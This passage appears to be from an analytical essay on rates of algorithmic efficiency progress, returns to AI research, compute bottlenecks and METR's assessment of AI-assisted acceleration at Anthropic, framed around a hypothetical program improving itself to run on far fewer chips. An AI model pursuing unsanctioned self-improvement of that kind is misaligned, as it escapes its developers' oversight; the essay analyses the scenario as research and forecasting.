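Predicting text is also an indirect measure of what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then looked at families of models whose members differed in size but shared the same algorithms and data, to see what extra computation achieves by itself. On average, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.72) added 0.168 points, so a tenfold increase added about 0.39. Meanwhile, better software was adding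 about 0.297 points a year at constant compute. The yearly saving in computation is

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain, because a small change in the 0.168 changes it a lot. Ho and colleagues had only three usable model families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies a saving of about 4-fold a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 family about 20-fold. Taking all the uncertainty into account, they give a range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. When they followed the models with the best software at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose from 6 to 9.

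The highest estimates are for catching up to a capability that somebody has already achieved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a summary of one such analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The analysis groups models by capability and measures how fast the training compute for each group has fallen. The median reduction was 16-fold a year. The author expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

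Readers discussing the full post on LessWrong pointed out that newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions in training, or to have been trained for the tests. This would make them look more efficient than they are. The author accepted these limitations. At least one critic still agreed that a threefold yearly gain is too low an estimate for catching up.

These estimates differ largely because the 2024 one counts only gains in predicting text. The later ones are based on tests of ability, so they also include gains from what developers do after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason at length. MacAskill and Moorhouse report an informal estimate by Anthropic that such methods give a further threefold gain each year, which would raise a threefold yearly gain to ninefold. Catching up can also be easier than leading, because a developer who follows knows that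 the result is possible, can copy published methods and can often train on a leading model's answers.

Catching up is the more relevant measure for the cost argument, because the program only has to reproduce thinking it can already do. But gains made after the main training run can make thinking more expensive. A model that reasons for 2,000 tokens may match a much larger model that answers in 20. The analyst records this as a saving in training compute, but the owner has to pay for the 2,000 tokens each time the model answers.

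### Savings that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. They started from the 2024 estimate of a 22,000-fold reduction in the computation needed between 2012 and 2023, and tested the best-known improvements one at a time.

Researchers removed each improvement from a small modern transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the main type of language network before transformers. Together, all the tested changes, including the move from the LSTM, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives a larger factor, 21.7,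 because some of the improvements overlap.

The total rose to about 76 when it included other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their weights for each token. This left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues explain this by proposing that some improvements save more computation as training runs get larger. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, with at most 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the two curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the size of a notable training run in 2023, suggests that an LSTM would need 352 times as much computation as an early transformer.

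A second improvement also grew with scale. Developers had followed a recipe that gave large models too little training text, and a better recipe, called Chinchilla scaling, increased the number of weights and the amount of text equally. By 2023 this saved another factor of 3.7. The improvements that save the same amount at every scale contributed only 2.6, so the total is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

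Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a total of 3,360 before rounding, and 22,000 is 6.5 times that. On a logarithmic scale, where savings that multiply can be added, the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe account for 88% of their total.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how an analyst measuring the yearly rate could mistake hardware growth for new discoveries. Suppose a new method's advantage over an old one grows with computation. If the analyst keeps comparing the latest models with the old method, the measured saving will rise each year, even if researchers have only bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of models improves by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, and not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

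A developer who stays at a small scale therefore gains much less from better algorithms. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, one estimate is that algorithms may have become only about 20 times more efficient in a decade, or about 1.35 times a year, while chips became about 32 times better over the decade.

This is a problem for a program trying to train its successors on a cheap computer, and it also makes new methods harder to find. An improvement that helps a great deal at 10^22 FLOP may look modest or even harmful in a small experiment, so a program with few chips might discard it. The transformer fits Byrnes's picture only in part. It was a new kind of network that changed the relation between computation and performance, as he expects the next one to do, but its advantage was greatest for developers with the largest computers.

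These savings could still help the cost argument. They depend on the scale of training, and a model trained on a large cluster may later run on a single chip. A human-level program would presumably come from a very large training run, where a new scale-dependent method would save the most. Its owner could get that saving once, but it would not keep growing each year as it did in the historical data, because the program only has to stay at human level.

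The result also depends on extrapolating from models with millions of weights to models with many billions. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their totals are sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve, and that nobody has worked as hard on scaling LSTMs as on scaling transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had concluded that improvements whose benefit grows with scale were negligible. In its tests, a version of the statistical model that allowed only this kind of progress did about as well as versions with no progress. That conclusion came from fitting curves to historical language models that differ in many ways, so the controlled experiments deserve more weight for the inventions they covered, though they covered very little about data and nothing after 2023.

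One measurement with a fixed target is less discouraging. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or by a factor of about 2.55 a year for seven years. GPT-2 was small by current standards but larger than any model in the LSTM experiments. So large savings are possible for fairly small models, even if the smallest ones hardly benefit.

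### Better text or better algorithms?

Much of this progress may have come from better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared changes in models between 2019 and 2025 with changes in the text they learned from, and found that most of the gain came from the data. GPT-2 learned mostly from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections draw on the whole internet, and their makers train a separate program to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han still warn against concluding that work on the models themselves mattered little.

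Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that data quality may explain most algorithmic progress. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

If most savings come from data, a program trying to make itself cheaper to run would spend much of its time choosing, cleaning and writing training text for its successor, and less on its own code than the early writers imagined. A program that can read quickly and judge what it reads might be very good at this, but it would still have to train models to find out whether the new text is better.

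### What prices can tell us

Training compute is only an indirect guide to the cost of running a model. The price that customers pay for a fixed level of ability is more direct, but it mixes software progress with cheaper chips and lower profits. For example, suppose a company charges $10 for a task that costs it $5 in computing. A year later, competitors have forced it to charge $1 for the same task, which now costs it 80 cents. The price has fallen 10 times, but the cost has fallen only 6.25 times. If a dollar also buys 1.4 times as much computation as before, the task takes

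6.25 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 4.5

times less computation. Less than half of the tenfold fall in price, on an ordinary scale, is a saving in computation.

Researchers at MIT FutureTech, the group behind the LSTM experiments, have made this kind of correction with real prices. They looked only at open models, which any company can download and offer, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a saving of about 3 times a year.

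*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), also by Byrnes, compares this figure with Epoch AI's halving time of eight months and a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a fourfold improvement a year. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Epoch AI's figure describes the computation needed to train a model and MIT FutureTech's describes the cost of using one, which could fall at quite different rates.

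### How long does a thousandfold saving take?

If the computation needed falls by a factor g each year, a thousandfold saving takes

log(1,000) ÷ log(g) years

| What the estimate measures | Yearly saving | Years to a thousandfold saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very small training runs | 1.35 times | 23 |
| Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.55 times | 7.4 |
| Historical trend in text prediction | 3 times | 6.3 |
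| Capability on many tests, central estimate | 6 times | 3.9 |
| Catching up, median | 16 times | 2.5 |
| Capability on many tests, top of the range | 50 times | 1.8 |

These figures are based on each rate staying constant for the whole period, although efficiency gains may slow as the easiest ones run out. The figures also exclude any speedup that AI might bring.

All the rates in the table are for the compute needed to train a model, but the program in the earlier example had to reduce the hardware it runs on from 1,000 chips to one. If a developer follows the Chinchilla recipe and cuts the number of weights and the amount of training text by the same factor, a thousandfold fall in training compute makes the model only about 32 times smaller, because training compute depends on the product of the two (32 × 32 ≈ 1,000). Each token then takes about 1/32 as much compute to produce. Making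 the model a thousand times smaller would need a millionfold fall in training compute, which takes twice as long as a thousandfold fall. That would be 12.6 years if training compute falls 3 times a year, 7.7 years at 6 times and 3.5 years at 50 times.

Developers can do better than this by training a small model on much more text than the recipe recommends, or by distilling a large model into it. By MIT FutureTech's estimate, which directly concerns the cost of running a model, going from 1,000 chips to one would take 6.3 years. A program that did the same in six months would have to find savings nearly 13 times as fast.

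## Would each improvement make the next one easier to find?

A program that halves its running costs can put twice as many copies to work on the next saving. But the next saving will probably be harder to find, because the program took the easier ones first. Premise 5 depends on which effect is stronger. Nobody can test this yet on a human-level program, and small trials such as the AIDE² ignition test were too short to settle it. Economists and forecasters have therefore looked at how much research past improvements needed.

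In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky made returns on cognitive reinvestment the central question. If an AI uses its thinking to improve its hardware or its methods of thought, how much more thinking can it then do? He looked for evidence in chess programs, computer chips and human evolution. He thought evolution counted against sharply diminishing returns, because natural selection kept enlarging our ancestors' brains. That evidence is suggestive at best, since our ancestors did not use their larger brains to design still larger ones.

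### Harder ideas and more researchers

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume, partly because good ideas become harder to find. In the best-known example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI research has also used up some easy gains that can't be discovered again. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicate text from training data and adopting the Chinchilla recipe in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

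So the next improvement will usually be harder to find, but the chip example shows that progress could still speed up. Density doubled about 20 times over those four decades, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times (2^4.2 ≈ 18), so each doubling of researchers brought roughly five doublings of density. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, as it might if the researchers were programs running on the chips, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

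Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, where one slow step delays all the others. The most likely bottleneck in AI research is experiments, which the simplest model of self-improvement leaves out.

### How fast would the doublings come?

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) begins with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same computer can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers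 as the one before.

A single number can describe this. The returns to software research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Cumulative effort includes all the research that anyone has ever done in the field. For efficiency to double once, this total has to grow by a factor of

2^(1/r)

The total grows by the same factor at every doubling, so each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Meanwhile the chips run twice as many copies, which do research twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore

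2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.41 times as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. The six months for the first doubling in the table is an assumption. Ten doublings would make the program 1,024 times more efficient, enough to run on one chip instead of 1,000.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Ten doublings |
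| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 27 years |

If r is above 1, software gains make AI progress accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows down, though software can still improve a lot if the first doublings are fast. In one example, r is 0.7 but the first doubling takes only a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so after ten months the program is about 32 times more efficient and needs about 31 chips instead of 1,000.

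### What the model leaves out

With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would take only about 20 months in total, leaving the program infinitely efficient, which is impossible. As software approaches the best possible efficiency, r must fall to zero, and nobody knows how far away that limit is. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect it just above human level. They argue that people are the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and are unlikely to be the most intelligent possible.

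The model also assumes that ten researchers do as much in one month as one researcher does in ten. In practice, they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by a factor of only 2^λ, where λ is less than 1. If r is still the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, the ratio between one doubling time and the next becomes

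2^(λ(1/r − 1))

With λ = 0.5, successive doublings take 6, 5.0, 4.2 and 3.6 months if r = 2, and 6, 7.0, 8.1 and 9.4 months if r = 0.7. The penalty brings both cases closer to steady growth, but progress still accelerates only when r = 2. Eth and Davidson expect the penalty to be smaller for AIs than for people, because copies of an AI can share what they know more easily, although they also share blind spots.

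The largest simplification is the assumption that research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. This holds only if the program does all of the research and the research requires nothing but thinking. Real AI research also needs computation for experiments and time to train each new model.

### Estimating r from past research

While people do the research, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every eight months and effort doubles every twelve, r is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. Software progress is hard to measure, as the wide range of estimates for language models shows, and research effort is even harder to measure.

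Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Main weakness as a guide to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Measures the cost of training, not running |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs did not use neural networks |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Measures savings in data, not computation |
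| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | Few use neural networks |
| Linear programming, used in planning | 1.1 | Few use neural networks |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Infers effort from US programming jobs and degrees |

They give most weight to image recognition, where the range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research effort there by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. A student's only paper therefore counts as much as a leading researcher's whole year of work, and people in companies who publish nothing are not counted.

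Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is about 1 to 4, higher than the image recognition estimate alone suggests. They adjusted upwards because historical measures of efficiency leave out improvements made after the main training run, and because more capable AI also does better research. They think each of these might double r. It is reasonable to adjust upwards for both reasons, but the size of each adjustment is little more than a guess. Without these adjustments, the evidence that r exceeds 1 is weak.

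Later estimates have not narrowed the range much. For language models, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) arrived at 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article that Epoch AI published. Tadepalli, who compares the published figures, gets 1.07 from a mixture of sources in which the computation needed for fixed tasks falls 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies grows 2.4-fold:

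ln 2.5 ÷ ln 2.4 ≈ 1.07 (from the unrounded figures)

Counting only staff is a serious weakness, because the companies' computing power also grew very fast. Tadepalli reports that if research effort includes the computation for experiments, it has grown about 3.2-fold a year. Dividing by this larger growth rate lowers r to about 0.8. The same historical record can therefore give an r above or below 1, depending on whether software progress came from the researchers alone or also from running more experiments.

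### Can better thinking replace experiments?

A program that runs more copies of itself on the same chips adds researchers but no computing power. If every idea needs a large training run to test it, having a thousand times as many researchers mostly means a longer wait for computer time.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why the queue might not matter. Better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of the computation. Large numbers of AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also concentrate on scaffolds and prompts, which need few large training runs. Eth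 and Davidson also suggest that AI researchers might design intelligent programs directly, without training, as people tried to do before neural networks became dominant. That would be a return to the seed AI picture, although people found the approach very hard.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can replace computation. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits the total. With equal weights on computation K and labour L, and σ not equal to 1, research effort is

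(½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and self-improvement then raises L to 1,000. With σ = 2, research effort rises from 1 to about 266. With σ = 0.5, it rises only to about 2, and no number of additional researchers could raise it above 2.

Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is above 1, acceleration requires r to exceed 1, as in the simple model. When σ is below 1, it requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion on their own, and Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

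One study estimated σ, a measure of how easily researchers can replace computation, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It first looked at how research computation per employee changed as computation became cheaper relative to wages. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace computation. The study then repeated the analysis using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest current models, instead of units of computation. This gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

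Both answers come from the same spending record. The companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computation as its price fell. They seemed to be using it in place of labour, which makes the two look like substitutes. But the largest models grew faster than computation got cheaper, so the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. If the companies spent a growing share on experiments even as these got more expensive, they probably couldn't do without them, which makes experiments and labour look like complements.

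The data don't show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI used a third as much computation for research as for training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. The number of full-size experiments is research computation divided by training computation, so assuming a fixed ratio holds that number constant. They acknowledge that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio itself is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

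The higher estimate of σ is also less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but in one check the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computation differently. That is slightly below 1, the level under which computation becomes a bottleneck in the long run.

### Smaller targets need smaller experiments

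The compute objection is weaker against the cost argument than against an explosion of ever more capable AI. In the version of the model that counts full-size experiments, better algorithms don't increase the number a company can run, because it uses the saving to build a larger model and then needs larger experiments. If the goal is only to do the same thinking with less computation, the model doesn't have to grow, and full-size experiments can get smaller. If a tenfold saving applies to training as well as running, a full-size test of the next idea also takes a tenth of the computation, so the same chips can run ten times as many tests.

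However, Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important historical savings appear only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme illustration of what this could mean. Let A be the quality of a company's algorithms and T its training computation, and suppose that the capability of its AI is

min(A, T) × T

As long as A is smaller than T, better algorithms produce better AI. Once A reaches T, better algorithms don't help until the company buys more chips. A program confined to a fixed cluster would stop improving at that point. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their companies kept buying larger computers, and they had little reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

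Direct experiments could answer the question better than more analysis of company accounts, as Ho and Whitfill have argued. Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of staff and computation, then compare their progress. To reduce the expense, they propose replacing some of the staff with AI agents. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. Their guesses would be weak evidence about a thousandfold change, but could at least show whether experiments already limit progress.

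### Has the loop become strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also calculated whether AI systems already help AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. In their model, research makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI makes research more productive. They multiply the strengths of these three links, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1.

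For the first link they use an r of 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. For the second they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests, and find that it rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency is multiplied by e (about 2.72). The condition for acceleration is therefore

1 × 6.5 × (gain in research productivity per index point) > 1

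Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so for the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so replacing the older model with the newer one would have to make Anthropic's research that much more productive.

Nobody has measured this gain directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Studies at that time found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain comes to 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. This is well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loops are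 not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appear to be getting stronger.

The conclusion is reasonable for the period as a whole, but it depends heavily on uncertain figures. The productivity gain comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the score is for Opus 4.8. An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

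The value of r matters just as much. With r at 1.8 instead of 1, a gain of 9% per point would be roughly enough, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is 1.89. But labour is only part of what research needs, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't make their company four times as productive, and the true gain in research output is probably smaller than the survey suggests.

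Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. AI is likely to help most with work that a computer can check quickly, such as speeding up the code that runs a model, but that code may already be almost as fast as it can get. Progress could then accelerate only until the parts that AI can't improve account for most of the computation, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at other work.

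Revenue could add a second feedback loop to the one through software. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, data and experiments. This could accelerate AI progress even if software gains alone are too weak to do so, but it depends on factories and power stations as well as programs. That dependence also weakens the cost argument's claim that a program could make the savings on the computer it already has.

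### Running more cheaply and doing more kinds of work

Most models of self-improvement assume that enough copies of a weak AI are as good as one strong AI. Tadepalli objects that this makes little sense for research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and it grows only when AI takes over tasks that previously needed a person. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computation. Doing a task better counts as greater efficiency, because Tadepalli treats one excellent answer as equivalent to many adequate ones.

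Greater efficiency alone is not enough because the remaining human tasks become a bottleneck. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks, and its running costs fall almost to zero. The automated half is now practically free, but the company still has the same number of people to do the other half. With Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another (σ = 0.61), total research can never exceed 5.9 times what the people would achieve without AI. The general limit, where α is the share of tasks that AI can do, is

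(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times the research of the people alone

Raising α from 50% to 75% lifts the limit from 5.9 to about 35. If α stops rising, the limit stays fixed while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

Greater capability alone also fails, because it doesn't let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AIs that do the work of another 3,000. If AI learns to do more kinds of tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, so it can never have more than the equivalent of 4,000 researchers. A fixed workforce makes slower and slower progress as new ideas get harder to find. Efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers, just as population growth increases the number of human researchers.

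Both kinds of progress therefore have to be fast enough, which for Tadepalli means that the returns to each must exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the r of the earlier model, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
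| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

The simulations drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges consistent with published evidence. Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. It reflects the spread of the available estimates, and better data could raise or lower it substantially. The finding that efficiency returns are lower than capability returns is more robust, since it held in 80% of the simulations.

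### How firm are the two estimates?

For capability, Tadepalli starts from the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on a set of mostly software tasks. A model's horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software and the rest to more computation.

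The difficult step is estimating the share of all research work AI can do from the length of the tasks it can complete. Tadepalli inferred from how human working time divides between METR's shorter and longer tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. But this inference relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, while some AI research projects last for months. When Tadepalli fitted the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, it was much flatter, and using that curve would lower capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike the work of choosing a research direction.

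For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four measurements of how fast the computation for a fixed task falls. Half the weight goes to MIT FutureTech's estimate from the prices of open models. The other three concern training, and each has a sixth of the weight. Dividing each measurement by the growth in research staff shows how much they disagree:

| Measurement | Efficiency returns |
| --- | --- |
| Price of using open models | 1.36 |
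| Training language models | 1.15 |
| Training image recognition models | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.10 |

Three of the four figures are above 1, and the combined estimate is close to 1 partly because the fourth is so low. The fourth counts only the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale, and leaves out the move to transformers. That makes it sensible for a program training on a small computer but too pessimistic for one with a large cluster. The price measurement is the most relevant to running costs, although it comes from a few open models between April 2024 and November 2025. The staff growth figure covers a different period, starting in late 2022. According to Tadepalli, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would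 remove 24%.

The model also has no place for experiments. If they limit progress, efficiency returns above 1 may not be enough.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves research enough to sustain an acceleration, and find that it probably doesn't. Tadepalli calculates where the trends would eventually lead if they continued with a fixed number of people and chips. Both can be right, because the feedback loop could be too weak now and strong enough later, once AI does a larger share of the work.

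The cost argument starts at that later stage, with a program that can already do AI research. If no task needs a person, the human bottleneck disappears and only efficiency matters. Tadepalli warns that the two-part model is unsuitable for full automation, but Eth and Davidson's simple model describes that case. With r at Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 and a first doubling of six months, the next three doublings take 5.7, 5.5 and 5.2 months, which is too gradual a speed-up to call an explosion. At the top of the range, 2.52, they take 3.9, 2.6 and 1.7 months. At the bottom, 0.45, the second doubling takes 14 months and the third almost three years.

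## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Nobody has built a human-level program, but AI companies already use their best models to help make the next ones. If better AI speeds up AI research, as premise 5 requires, a company that relies heavily on its own models should now be improving them faster than it used to. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, spent eleven weeks investigating whether this has happened at Anthropic. It published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

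METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A summary reproduced on the blog thezvi says Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, surveys of how much AI helped each team, and figures on training computation, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not about particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a small number of its requests for data.

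METR accepts no payment for such work. But Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies give METR free use of their models, which it also needs for its other research.

### Two years of progress in one

METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

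The result depends a good deal on how one does the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, picks out two further figures from the assessment, which appear here with the others:

| Speed-up | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Main estimate from Anthropic's index |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.4 times | Analysis that includes other developers' models |
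| About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks |
| 1.7 times | Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with the model Claude Haiku 5.5 |

METR's main estimate is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The best evidence for a lasting acceleration therefore comes from models that outsiders cannot test.

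The lower figure of 1.4 may partly reflect Anthropic's position in the industry. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading developers. A company can catch up quickly without help from its own AI. But an analysis that mixes Anthropic's unreleased models with its rivals' public ones could understate how fast the whole field is moving.

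METR gives reasons why the acceleration could be smaller or larger than it appears. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look more impressive. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to verify. But it has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects, and some growth rates seem to have increased further in recent months.

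### Faster progress is not cheaper thinking

A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that a program or a language model can grade. One example is Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up training code. METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to tasks that are not well specified, such as choosing which idea deserves six months of work.

The index also measures what models can do without accounting for how much computation they use. A new model that scores higher by reasoning for longer costs more to run, but the cost argument needs a program that does the same thinking with less computation. METR saw figures on inference efficiency, which would be direct evidence on this point, but its published estimate of the acceleration uses the index.

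No model in the study rewrote itself. People directed the research with Claude's help, and the gains appeared in new models that Anthropic trained. METR reports that Anthropic's research advances mainly through AI assistance, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

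This is still evidence for a modest version of premise 5, in which better AI helps people make better AI. It is harder to tell whether the gains compound. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research once and then had no further effect, Anthropic would continue to gain a steady 19 points a year. The gains compound only if the models built at that pace raise it again. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or computation for training and experiments would hold back progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

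### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR had reasons to expect no large acceleration. Ideas get harder to find, and past progress depended on ever larger training runs, so doubling the pace would need a remarkable increase in something else. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an August 2025 survey in which experts and skilled forecasters gave only an 8–20% chance that effective compute (computation adjusted for better software) would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

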